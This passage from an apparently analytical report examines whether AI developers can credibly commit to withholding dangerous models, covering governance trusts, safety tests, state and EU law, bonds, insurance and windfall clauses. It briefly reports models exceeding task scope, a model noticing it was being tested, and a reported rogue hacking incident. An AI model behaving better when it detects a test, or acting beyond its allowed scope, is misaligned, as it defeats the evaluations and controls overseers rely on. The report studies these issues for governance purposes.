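OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, may earn more from being trusted. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argued late that year that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. If he is right, Anthropic would lose sales if customers stopped believing in its caution, whereas a shop that advertises on Instagram has little reason to care whether Meta keeps its promises about AI. A company that depends on AI therefore gains more from launching a model but also loses more if it is caught breaking a promise. The best-documented delays of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic,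 although journalists and governments also watched those two companies most closely.

### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion. A listing often exposes managers to shareholders who want faster growth, but Anthropic's new shareholders cannot vote its managers out. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. The company is also legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct.

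The Los Angeles Times commentary objects that public shareholders have no voice in how Anthropic is run. This partly helps the company keep a promise not to deploy a risky system, because those shareholders cannot force a launch, but they also cannot stop the founders from breaking the promise. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, so the arrangement mostly protects the founders' ability to act on their own judgment. Founder control is not in itself a sign of caution, since Meta's founder also controls a majority of his company's votes.

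Shareholders can still sell, and the share price matters to the people who decide on launches. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year. Those who must wait could lose a lot of money in the meantime if there were a disaster, but also if a delay disappointed the market.

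Anthropic's listing makes a short delay easier to afford. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* put the proceeds from the sale at about $79 billion. Together these are three times the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months, but only about a quarter of the $826 billion due after that, nearly all of which is for computing power and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds that Anthropic expects to pay perhaps another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts. The company can therefore withhold a model for some months but cannot go for years without growing.

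Anthropic's statements to investors are mixed evidence on this question. It told them that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, Financial Express reports. It also warned that a serious incident at any developer could damage its business through a public backlash and new regulation (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). That risk gives Anthropic a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful, but its own restraint can protect it from only part of the danger.

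A prospectus does little for people who do not own shares. Investors who lose money because a company misled them may be able to sue, but a prospectus gives no such claim to people harmed by a model. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus for the public.

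In October, thezvi read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and thought the document played down the costs the company was willing to bear for safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further than the prospectus, saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure". This promise sets no threshold, and Anthropic judges for itself when it is confident enough. Eleven days later, the company announced the six-week delay in training its next model, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its shares rose that day, so Anthropic has yet to show what it would do if investors punished it for being careful.

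## What must a developer have inside the company to be able to refuse?

Even a developer with every reason to keep its promise needs *safety capacity*, the ability to detect a risk, reduce it and stop a launch because of it. If nobody measures what a model can do, the developer may deploy one that crosses its risk threshold, breaking its promise without knowing. If it finds a danger but has no safeguard, it must hold the model back indefinitely, and the pressure to release it grows with every month of lost sales. And the safety team can't stop a launch if managers are free to ignore its decision.

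Weakness in one ability can cancel out much of the benefit of strength in another. Suppose a developer has no safeguard to add, its tests catch 90% of dangerous models, and the people who object to a launch get their way half the time. It will withhold only 45% of the models it promised to withhold.

### What a test can show

Tests can show that a model is capable of a dangerous task more conclusively than they can show that it isn't. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. A few clear examples are enough to establish a fault like that, but no number of well-behaved runs could have proved that it was absent.

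The same problem affects tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a model fails in all 30 attempts to break into a well-defended network. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would also fail all 30 attempts in 40% of such tests, yet a criminal who ran it 100 times would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 3%, the developer needs about 100 failures in a row. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000, and each attempt may take days.

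Repeating a test doesn't help if the test itself is misleading. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that its situation looked like a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, repeating the test will only make the developer more confident in a wrong conclusion.

### Who has to prove what

When tests are inconclusive, whether a developer deploys a model depends on who bears the burden of proof. Its policy could be to withhold only models that are probably dangerous, or to withhold every model it cannot show to be safe.

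Suppose that one in ten new models has a dangerous ability. A weak test raises the alarm for 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. A strong test raises it for 98% and 5%. The two rules then work as follows:

| Test result | Chance that the model is dangerous | "Withhold if danger is more likely than not" | "Withhold unless the chance of danger is below 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test, alarm | 31% | Release | Withhold |
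| Weak test, no alarm | 2.7% | Release | Withhold |
| Strong test, alarm | 69% | Withhold | Withhold |
| Strong test, no alarm | 0.2% | Release | Release |

The result of the weak test doesn't affect whether a developer releases a model. A developer following the lenient rule releases every model, and one following the strict rule releases none, even though nine in ten are harmless. Few companies could afford to follow the strict rule for long without a better test.

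OpenAI slowed down GPT-6 Astra without waiting for proof that the model had critical hacking abilities, because it "cannot rule out" that it did, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). One way for a model to reach that level is to write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human guidance, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI To Slow Down Astra Model Release Over 'Critical' Cyber Capabilities*. Confirmation came on 1 September. If OpenAI had waited for it, the company would have spent more than three weeks working on the model under weaker controls.

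The burden of proof can also shift under pressure. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in the cold. The presidential commission on the accident heard testimony that the engineers had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when they were used to proving that a launch was safe. They could not prove it, and their managers approved the launch.

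Sam Altman has said that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence that its models stay aligned with human goals at every stage of training, according to the Ukrainian outlet Fraza (*OpenAI призупинила тестування штучного інтелекту через нові ризики*). It matters a lot who decides whether the evidence is strong enough, because the people waiting to launch have a reason to accept weaker evidence.

### Safeguards that end a refusal

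OpenAI also halted internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security standards. According to Asianet Newsable, these include stronger encryption for the model's weights, limits on its network connections, sealed test environments, and automatic monitoring of its reasoning. The company knew how to build these protections, so teams could expect to restart once they were in place. If a danger has no known safeguard, a developer that promises to wait for one could be waiting for years.

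Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In the paper's scenario, a lab must keep the monthly chance of a catastrophe below a fixed limit. Without new safety knowledge, its final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so the lab has to halve the risk nearly six times. If it devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes a little over 17 months.

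In this scenario, development would normally take 18 months, and the lab can delay a further 12 before a rival catches up. The safety research takes 17 months, which fits within those 30. But if the research is half as productive, it takes about 34 months, and the lab must either exceed the risk limit or lose its lead. These exact figures come from one forecasting group's judgments, so they are less useful than the warning that a developer may be unable to keep a promise of both safety and a place at the front.

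Better safeguards make a promise cheaper to keep. The developer in the earlier examples has a reputation worth $4.5 billion, so it would break a promise that cost $6 billion to keep. If a safeguard will be ready in three months and waiting for it costs only $1 billion, the developer keeps the promise as long as outsiders have at least a 22% chance of recognising a breach.

However, a safeguard also leads developers to approve models they would otherwise have refused. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a safeguard would reduce it to 0.05%. If the developer would certainly have withheld the model without the safeguard, the safeguard raises the risk from zero to 0.05%. If there was a 20% chance that the developer would have released it anyway, the safeguard lowers the expected risk from 0.2% to 0.05%. The safeguard therefore reduces the risk unless the developer was at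 least 95% certain to refuse, and judging by the record so far, few developers could claim that. Users also get some benefit from the approval.

A safeguard that works less well than its developer believes is more troubling. If the remaining risk is really 0.5%, the safeguard makes people safer only if the developer was less than 50% likely to refuse to deploy the system without it.

### Better controls, more deployment

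Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, finds a similar effect among firms that adopt AI rather than develop it. Each firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on preventing breaches. A more capable system is more useful, but to get the most from it, the firm gives it access to more data and more authority to act. If the firm's controls are weak, an attacker who takes over the system can do more damage.

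Let θ be the system's capability, μ the firm's readiness to use it, and λ how much damage a breach does, which good access controls reduce. When λθ is at least 1, Choi's equations imply that the most profitable level of deployment is

θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

With μ = 5, the results are:

| Capability | Deployment with weak controls (λ = 4) | Deployment with strong controls (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
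| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |

With weak controls, a firm at first deploys less as its AI improves, because the danger grows faster than the benefit. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. In this example, strong controls remove the paradox. At a capability of 4, they triple deployment. They also raise the expected damage from breaches from 8 to 12 units, because the firm uses so much more AI, but its profit still rises from 2 to 18.

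A developer could respond the same way to better safeguards. It might go further, because Choi's firms count the damage from their own breaches, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the developer. Choi also assumes that capability and access go together, which would not hold for a firm that gave each system only the access it needed.

### Computing power for safety research

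Safety research competes for computing power with customers and with research on more capable models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a lab should take computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research. The lab in the paper starts with half of its computing power in capability research and 5% in safety research, the same division as in Gan's model of competing labs.

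A developer could take computing power for safety work from its customer services without delaying new capabilities, though it would lose sales. In the main scenario, taking about two months' worth of services from customers lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, provided that the developer does more of the safety work early.

If the computing power comes from capability research instead, safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that capability research is the better source if less than about 63.5% of the lab's computing power could serve customers once that research is over. It can also be the better source when it already uses a very large share of the computing power. At least 73% of one frontier lab's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to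 its 2026 accounts, which in Gan's model makes capability research the better source.

Gan also finds that a lab loses little by committing to a fixed share for safety before it knows how productive the research will be, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. Such work is also hard to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could meet a target for safety research partly by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

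OpenAI made a commitment of this kind in July 2023, when it promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In May 2024, both of its leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing 20%.

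Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing power it promised would have shrunk as a share of the company's total, because the amount was fixed at 20% of what the company had in 2023. If the total doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, that amount would be only 1.25% of the total two years later. The promise also named no yearly amount and gave nobody outside the company the right to check it. A team could therefore run short of computing power for months before anyone could say that OpenAI had broken the promise.

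### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguish *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, from *real authority*, actual control over it. A board may have the formal authority to stop a launch, but if only the managers understand the model, the board will usually follow their recommendation, which gives the managers real authority.

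In their model, let *E* be the chance that the board learns enough to judge for itself and *e* the chance that the managers do. The managers in effect make the decision with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If the board has a 20% chance of knowing enough to decide for itself (*E* = 0.2) and the managers have a 90% chance (*e* = 0.9), the managers decide 72% of the time. If the board hires its own experts and raises *E* to 0.6, this falls to 36%. Aghion and Tirole also show that subordinates gain real authority when their superiors have too much to review or a decision is urgent, and both are likely just before a launch.

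In the theoretical model, nothing goes ahead if neither side knows enough to choose. But a company with a launch date will release its AI system by default, so a board that learns nothing will probably approve the release.

A safety team's authority also affects how hard the team looks for danger. If managers overrule the team 60% of the time, it can expect only 40% of the problems it finds to affect the decision, so it has less reason to keep looking. Giving the team the final decision would encourage it to look harder, but the company would have to accept some refusals it disagrees with.

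OpenAI's board crisis in 2023 showed how far formal authority can differ from real authority. On 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they lacked the information to oversee him closely and the support to make his dismissal last.

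### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has since given more specific powers to its Safety and Security Committee, which it set up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Under these conditions, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

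These powers go beyond giving advice. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer, which keeps him informed without making him share responsibility for profits. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the Foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board. Those directors could replace the committee's members, so the committee's independence from the company depends largely on people who also run the company.

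There is no public record of the committee stopping a launch. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* covered the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra without mentioning the committee. The article quoted OpenAI's Saachi Jain saying the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The committee may have been involved, or managers may have cancelled the model knowing that the committee could stop them. Outsiders cannot tell, so the cancellation does little to show that the committee would overrule managers who wanted to launch.

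Jain said OpenAI also wants its internal development to be safe, but she applied the high bar to release. The attorneys general likewise mention halting a release. It is less clear whether the committee could stop employees from using a model.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has wider but less direct power. It can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, which Anthropic phased in as time passed and it raised money, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust also advises the board and management but does not run daily operations. The prospectus gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Trustees who objected to a launch would therefore have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the managers, and the model could be on sale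 before this was done.

The threat of removal may still make directors listen. But replacing a board is so drastic that trustees would probably reserve it for a lasting conflict, and they might never consider a single launch serious enough. The trust's power to approve risk reports that cite a rival's conduct is a more practical check.

The trustees choose their own successors, so managers cannot simply appoint friendlier ones. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, reported that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined them in July 2026, and that critics still question the trust's structure. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The blogger thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees have great formal authority but need others, such as the company's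 staff or an outside auditor, to tell them when a model is dangerous.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Because the trust controls most of the board seats, stock exchange rules don't require the company's nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee and is the sister of Anthropic's chief executive.

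The founders' special share also gives them control over the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them can control that vote. By thezvi's reading, the founders would need employees' support to overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares for special matters, and their votes depend mostly on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

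| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The Foundation's board | The current trustees |
| Power over a launch | Can halt a release | Can replace most directors and must approve some risk reports |
| Who could overrule or weaken it | The Foundation's board, by replacing members | The founders and employees acting together |
| Public record of stopping a launch | None | None |

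OpenAI's committee is better equipped to stop a particular model, while Anthropic's trust is more independent of the people who run the company. Neither has yet shown publicly that it can use its power against managers who want to launch.

### Staff as enforcers

Employees can enforce a promise when formal bodies do not, because they know what is happening and the company needs them. Anthropic's annual revenue per employee was about $6.6 million in September 2026, according to its prospectus, as quoted by thezvi. At that rate, 300 resignations would put about $2 billion of yearly revenue at risk, as much as the gain from breaking a promise in the earlier example. This estimate is crude, because losing 300 leading researchers would do far more damage, while the company could replace many other employees within months.

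A threat to resign works best when many employees make it together, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. But those employees used the threat to bring back the chief executive, and many had money at stake because the company had been preparing to let staff sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Employees who own shares may lose money if deployment is delayed for long, so whether staff pressure supports a promise not to deploy depends on their financial interests as well as their beliefs.

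A company can withstand individual resignations more easily. Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment team's leaders, wrote as he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His criticism drew attention to the team's shortage of computing power, but the team still closed. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organization loses its strongest critics. If 20 of a safety team's 50 members would oppose a risky launch and 15 of them resign, only 5 of the remaining 35 would oppose it.

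A resignation can also attract wide attention without revealing a breach. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for about four months, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders cited him when calling senators to a private briefing. According to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a commentary hostile to Coxon, his announcement drew more than 123 million views within a day. But he produced no hidden document, and when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet."

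That answer means his resignation gave outsiders no evidence of a broken promise. His warning could still be right, because he was mainly predicting what competition would do to the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly endorsed the warning and kept his job. Someone in his position can keep objecting inside the company, and his willingness to speak suggests that Anthropic tolerates at least some public criticism.

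Employees who know of a specific breach face greater obstacles. They may have signed confidentiality agreements, and a detailed disclosure could reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse the model. Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign even though he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported on it. A sacrifice that large is good evidence of sincerity, but few people can afford one, so a promise that depends on such sacrifices will often go unenforced.

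## What could bind a developer to its refusal, and who could check?

Trustees and employees can enforce a promise only while they have influence inside the company, but laws, contracts and outside inspectors do not depend on that influence. They bind a developer most tightly when nobody can easily release it from the promise, when someone is likely to notice a breach, and when a breach would hurt the developer more than help it. The main weakness of current American law is that a developer can usually rewrite the policy it has to follow.

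### American laws on published frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, its safeguards and how it manages the risks of internal use. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

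The statute does not set thresholds or forbid any deployment. A developer breaks the law if it releases a model that its own framework rules out, but a developer with a vaguer framework could release the same model legally. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

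A developer can also release itself from its framework by changing it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In principle, it could amend the framework one day, launch the next and explain the change weeks later. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change. A company can also leave a promise out of the legally enforceable document. OpenAI covers its legal duties in its Frontier Governance Framework, so a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework may fall outside this part of SB 53.

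SB 53 makes breaches somewhat easier to notice. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from internal use. They may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. But only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and the largest penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a developer gains $6 billion by breaking its promise and has a reputation worth $4.5 billion, so it needs at least another $1.5 billion at stake to make keeping it worthwhile. A $1 million fine is less than a thousandth of that. A court's finding could matter more than the fine, because it would settle whether the developer broke its word.

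New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach, with faster incident reporting and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature's original version also banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not. Illinois's SB 315 likewise makes published frameworks enforceable. Congress could override all of these state laws.

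### The European code

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, regardless of their own policies. The European Commission can order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has also been able to fine them.

Most leading companies plan to comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and may revise them, but it must send the new version to the EU's AI Office. A company that weakens its criteria must still meet its duties under the Act.

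The largest fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, the amount missing in the example. For a fast-growing developer, last year's turnover may be much smaller than what it could gain this year. The Act also mainly covers models placed on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

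### When a safety promise is deceptive

American law also forbids companies to mislead the public, whether or not they have a framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, and it has long treated breaking a privacy policy as deceptive. A first case often ends in an order about the company's future conduct, and violating that order can be expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

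This kind of law punishes a company for misdescribing what it does or intends to do, but does not normally stop it from changing its intentions later. A developer that openly drops its promise before launching is therefore much safer legally than one that still advertises the promise after launch. Vague wording also protects a developer, since a regulator would struggle to prove that a risk was not "sufficiently minimized".

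Tom's Guide reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that the FTC had opened an industry-wide probe of AI laboratories. A probe does not establish that anyone broke the law, and the FTC can set aside an order after a case ends. It did this in December 2025 with its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, because it thought the order burdened innovation too much.

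California went further on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He claims that OpenAI became a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests, and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

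California is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). At that rate, a court would have to count 2.4 million violations to take back a gain of $6 billion. That is possible if each misled user counts as a violation, but unlikely if each incident does, since Bonta counts 80 incidents. Florida, which sued in June over the safety of ChatGPT, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*).

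Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices he objects to, which would remove the gain itself. He wants the company to change how it works too, and a court order requiring that would bind it more firmly than a framework, because only a court could lift the order. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the safety conditions of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring are in a binding agreement with Bonta. The company therefore cannot normally change those conditions alone either.

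| Law | Does it forbid deployment? | Can the developer rewrite its policy? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework does | Yes, with published reasons | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Only if the developer's own framework does | Yes, with published reasons | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, but the Act's own duties remain | In force, with fines since August |
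| Deception rules | No, but a court or regulator may restrict conduct | Yes, if it is honest about the change | FTC probe and state lawsuits |

### A bond large enough to matter

A developer could make up for small fines by posting a bond, which it would forfeit if it broke its promise. In the example, the bond must be larger if outsiders might miss a breach, and larger still if the holder might not collect. Let *r* be the chance that the holder collects once outsiders have recognised a breach. With the same symbols as before, the smallest sufficient bond is

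*H* = (*G* − *q* × *V*) / (*q* × *r*).

| Chance that outsiders recognise a breach | Bond if the holder always collects | Bond if the holder collects half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 80% | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| 50% | $7.5 billion | $15 billion |
| 25% | $19.5 billion | $39 billion |

A bond is expensive even for a developer that keeps its word. If investors expect a 12% return and the money earns 4% in safe assets, a $7.5 billion bond costs the developer $600 million a year. That is more than the $500 million a year it earns from being trusted, so it is unlikely to post the bond voluntarily. A $1.5 billion bond costs only $120 million a year. The holder might also seize the money by mistake, and a 2% yearly chance of that adds an expected $150 million to the annual cost of the larger bond.

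A developer's bond should be in cash or safe assets that an outside trustee controls, because the developer's own shares would lose much of their value in the same scandal that triggered the forfeit. Guarantees in the American coal industry have had a similar weakness. Coal companies must guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, and some states let large companies offer their own financial strength as the guarantee. Alpha, Arch and Peabody had more than $2 billion in such guarantees between them when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

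### Liability and insurance

A developer that breaks its promise can forfeit a bond before anyone is hurt, whereas liability usually requires an injury and a victim who can prove what caused it. As discussed earlier, liability for a catastrophe is also limited because a developer cannot pay more than it is worth.

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this limit. If a smaller accident shows that a developer was also risking a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) to reflect the larger risk. Suppose a deployment has a 10% chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage from the disaster is $1 billion. Since the smaller accident happens only one time in ten, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages each time it happens to make the developer account for the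 risk of disaster.

That award would be 100 times the victims' loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional, so American courts would probably reject it. The method also gives no warning if the first accident is the catastrophe.

Insurance could make a developer face such risks before anything goes wrong, through the premium it pays. But it also weakens the developer's reason to be careful, since the insurer pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer can inspect the developer, charge more for risky conduct, leave part of each loss with the developer, or refuse to cover a launch.

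Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because ordinary market pressure to prevent them is weakest. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because the developer would be paying premiums to itself.

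A mutual insurer would give developers a reason to watch each other, since each would help pay for a rival's disaster. If the law also prohibited deployment without insurance, the insurer could stop a launch by refusing to cover it. Most American regulators have weaker powers than that, although an insurer that depends on five clients may hesitate to refuse one of them.

Insurance does little about damage above the policy limit. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. That is worth $5 billion a year to society, but an insurer whose payout is capped at $10 billion would save only $5 million a year, so it would not demand the safeguard if it cost $100 million. Nobody has much experience pricing such disasters either. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, though he says the company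 did not fund the research.

### Giving away the prize

Penalties make a developer worse off if it breaks a promise. A *windfall clause*, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, instead reduces what a developer can gain from winning the race. Each developer agrees in advance to donate a large share of any extraordinary profit from AI to good causes.

Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Let *e* again be the enmity between firms, τ the share of the prize that the winner donates, and *w* how bad firms consider the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The firms then behave as if their enmity were only

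*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × *w*).

If every firm's ability is known, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by this number, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, *w* = 0.2 and a lead of 0.4, their formulas give the following results for two firms:

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0 |
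| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Both firms gain from the clause because it makes a disaster less likely and because the firm that loses the race also values the donation. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so that no firm could leave the cost to others. The clause achieves nothing if firms value donations no more than a disaster (*w* = 1).

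Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. The promise is harder to keep once a winner has its profits and the danger has passed, because its payoff is then 1 if it keeps everything and 0.86 if it donates 70%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner may also be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings. The clause makes the race safer only if firms believe beforehand that the winner will pay, so it needs a separate means of enforcement.

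If firms did believe it, a windfall clause could make a promise not to deploy easier to keep. In the earlier example, leadership worth $100 billion raised the gain from launching early to $7 billion. A firm that had to donate 60% of the $100 billion, and put no value on the donation, would gain only $4 billion from launching early. Its $4.5 billion reputation would then be enough to deter an early launch if outsiders had at least an 89% chance of recognising a breach.

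### Why a company cannot simply tie its own hands

A developer that writes its promise into the company's charter can still reverse it, because the board and shareholders can amend the charter. They can require a very large majority for amendments, which makes a hasty reversal harder, but they will often benefit if the company launches the system. If a nonprofit controls the company, the nonprofit's board can choose not to enforce the promise.

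Directors also have legal duties to use their judgment. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, have refused to enforce some contracts that would prevent directors from doing so. However, a 2024 amendment to Delaware law lets a company agree with shareholders not to take certain steps without a named person's consent. A developer could use such an agreement to give an outside body a veto over deployment, but the company and those shareholders could still cancel the agreement together.

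American courts usually refuse to enforce a contract penalty far above any reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and a charity that would receive $7.5 billion if a model were released may lose nothing from the release. Money already in a trust is safer than a promise to pay, though a court may still look closely at the arrangement's purpose.

The other difficulty is renegotiation. Suppose a developer must pay its lenders $3 billion if it breaks its promise. Breaking it would earn $6 billion but destroy a reputation worth $4.5 billion, a net gain of $1.5 billion, so the penalty is enough to deter the developer. But the developer can offer the lenders $500 million to cancel the clause. The lenders would gain by accepting, because otherwise the developer would keep its promise and they would get nothing. The developer could then break the promise and still come out $1 billion ahead.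 Consent would be harder to buy from thousands of scattered bondholders, or from a public body that may not accept payment.

A more drastic plan would destroy the model's weights or the company itself after a breach. Creditors could object that this destroys assets they rely on for repayment, and shareholders could sue. A government that considered the model important for national security might also block the plan. Such an irrevocable commitment would be dangerous anyway, since a mistaken test result could trigger it.

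### What each kind of checker can see

All these devices depend on someone noticing a breach. A launch is public, but many of a developer's promises concern internal tests, safeguards and models that nobody outside has heard of.

| Checker | What it can see of internal models | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|
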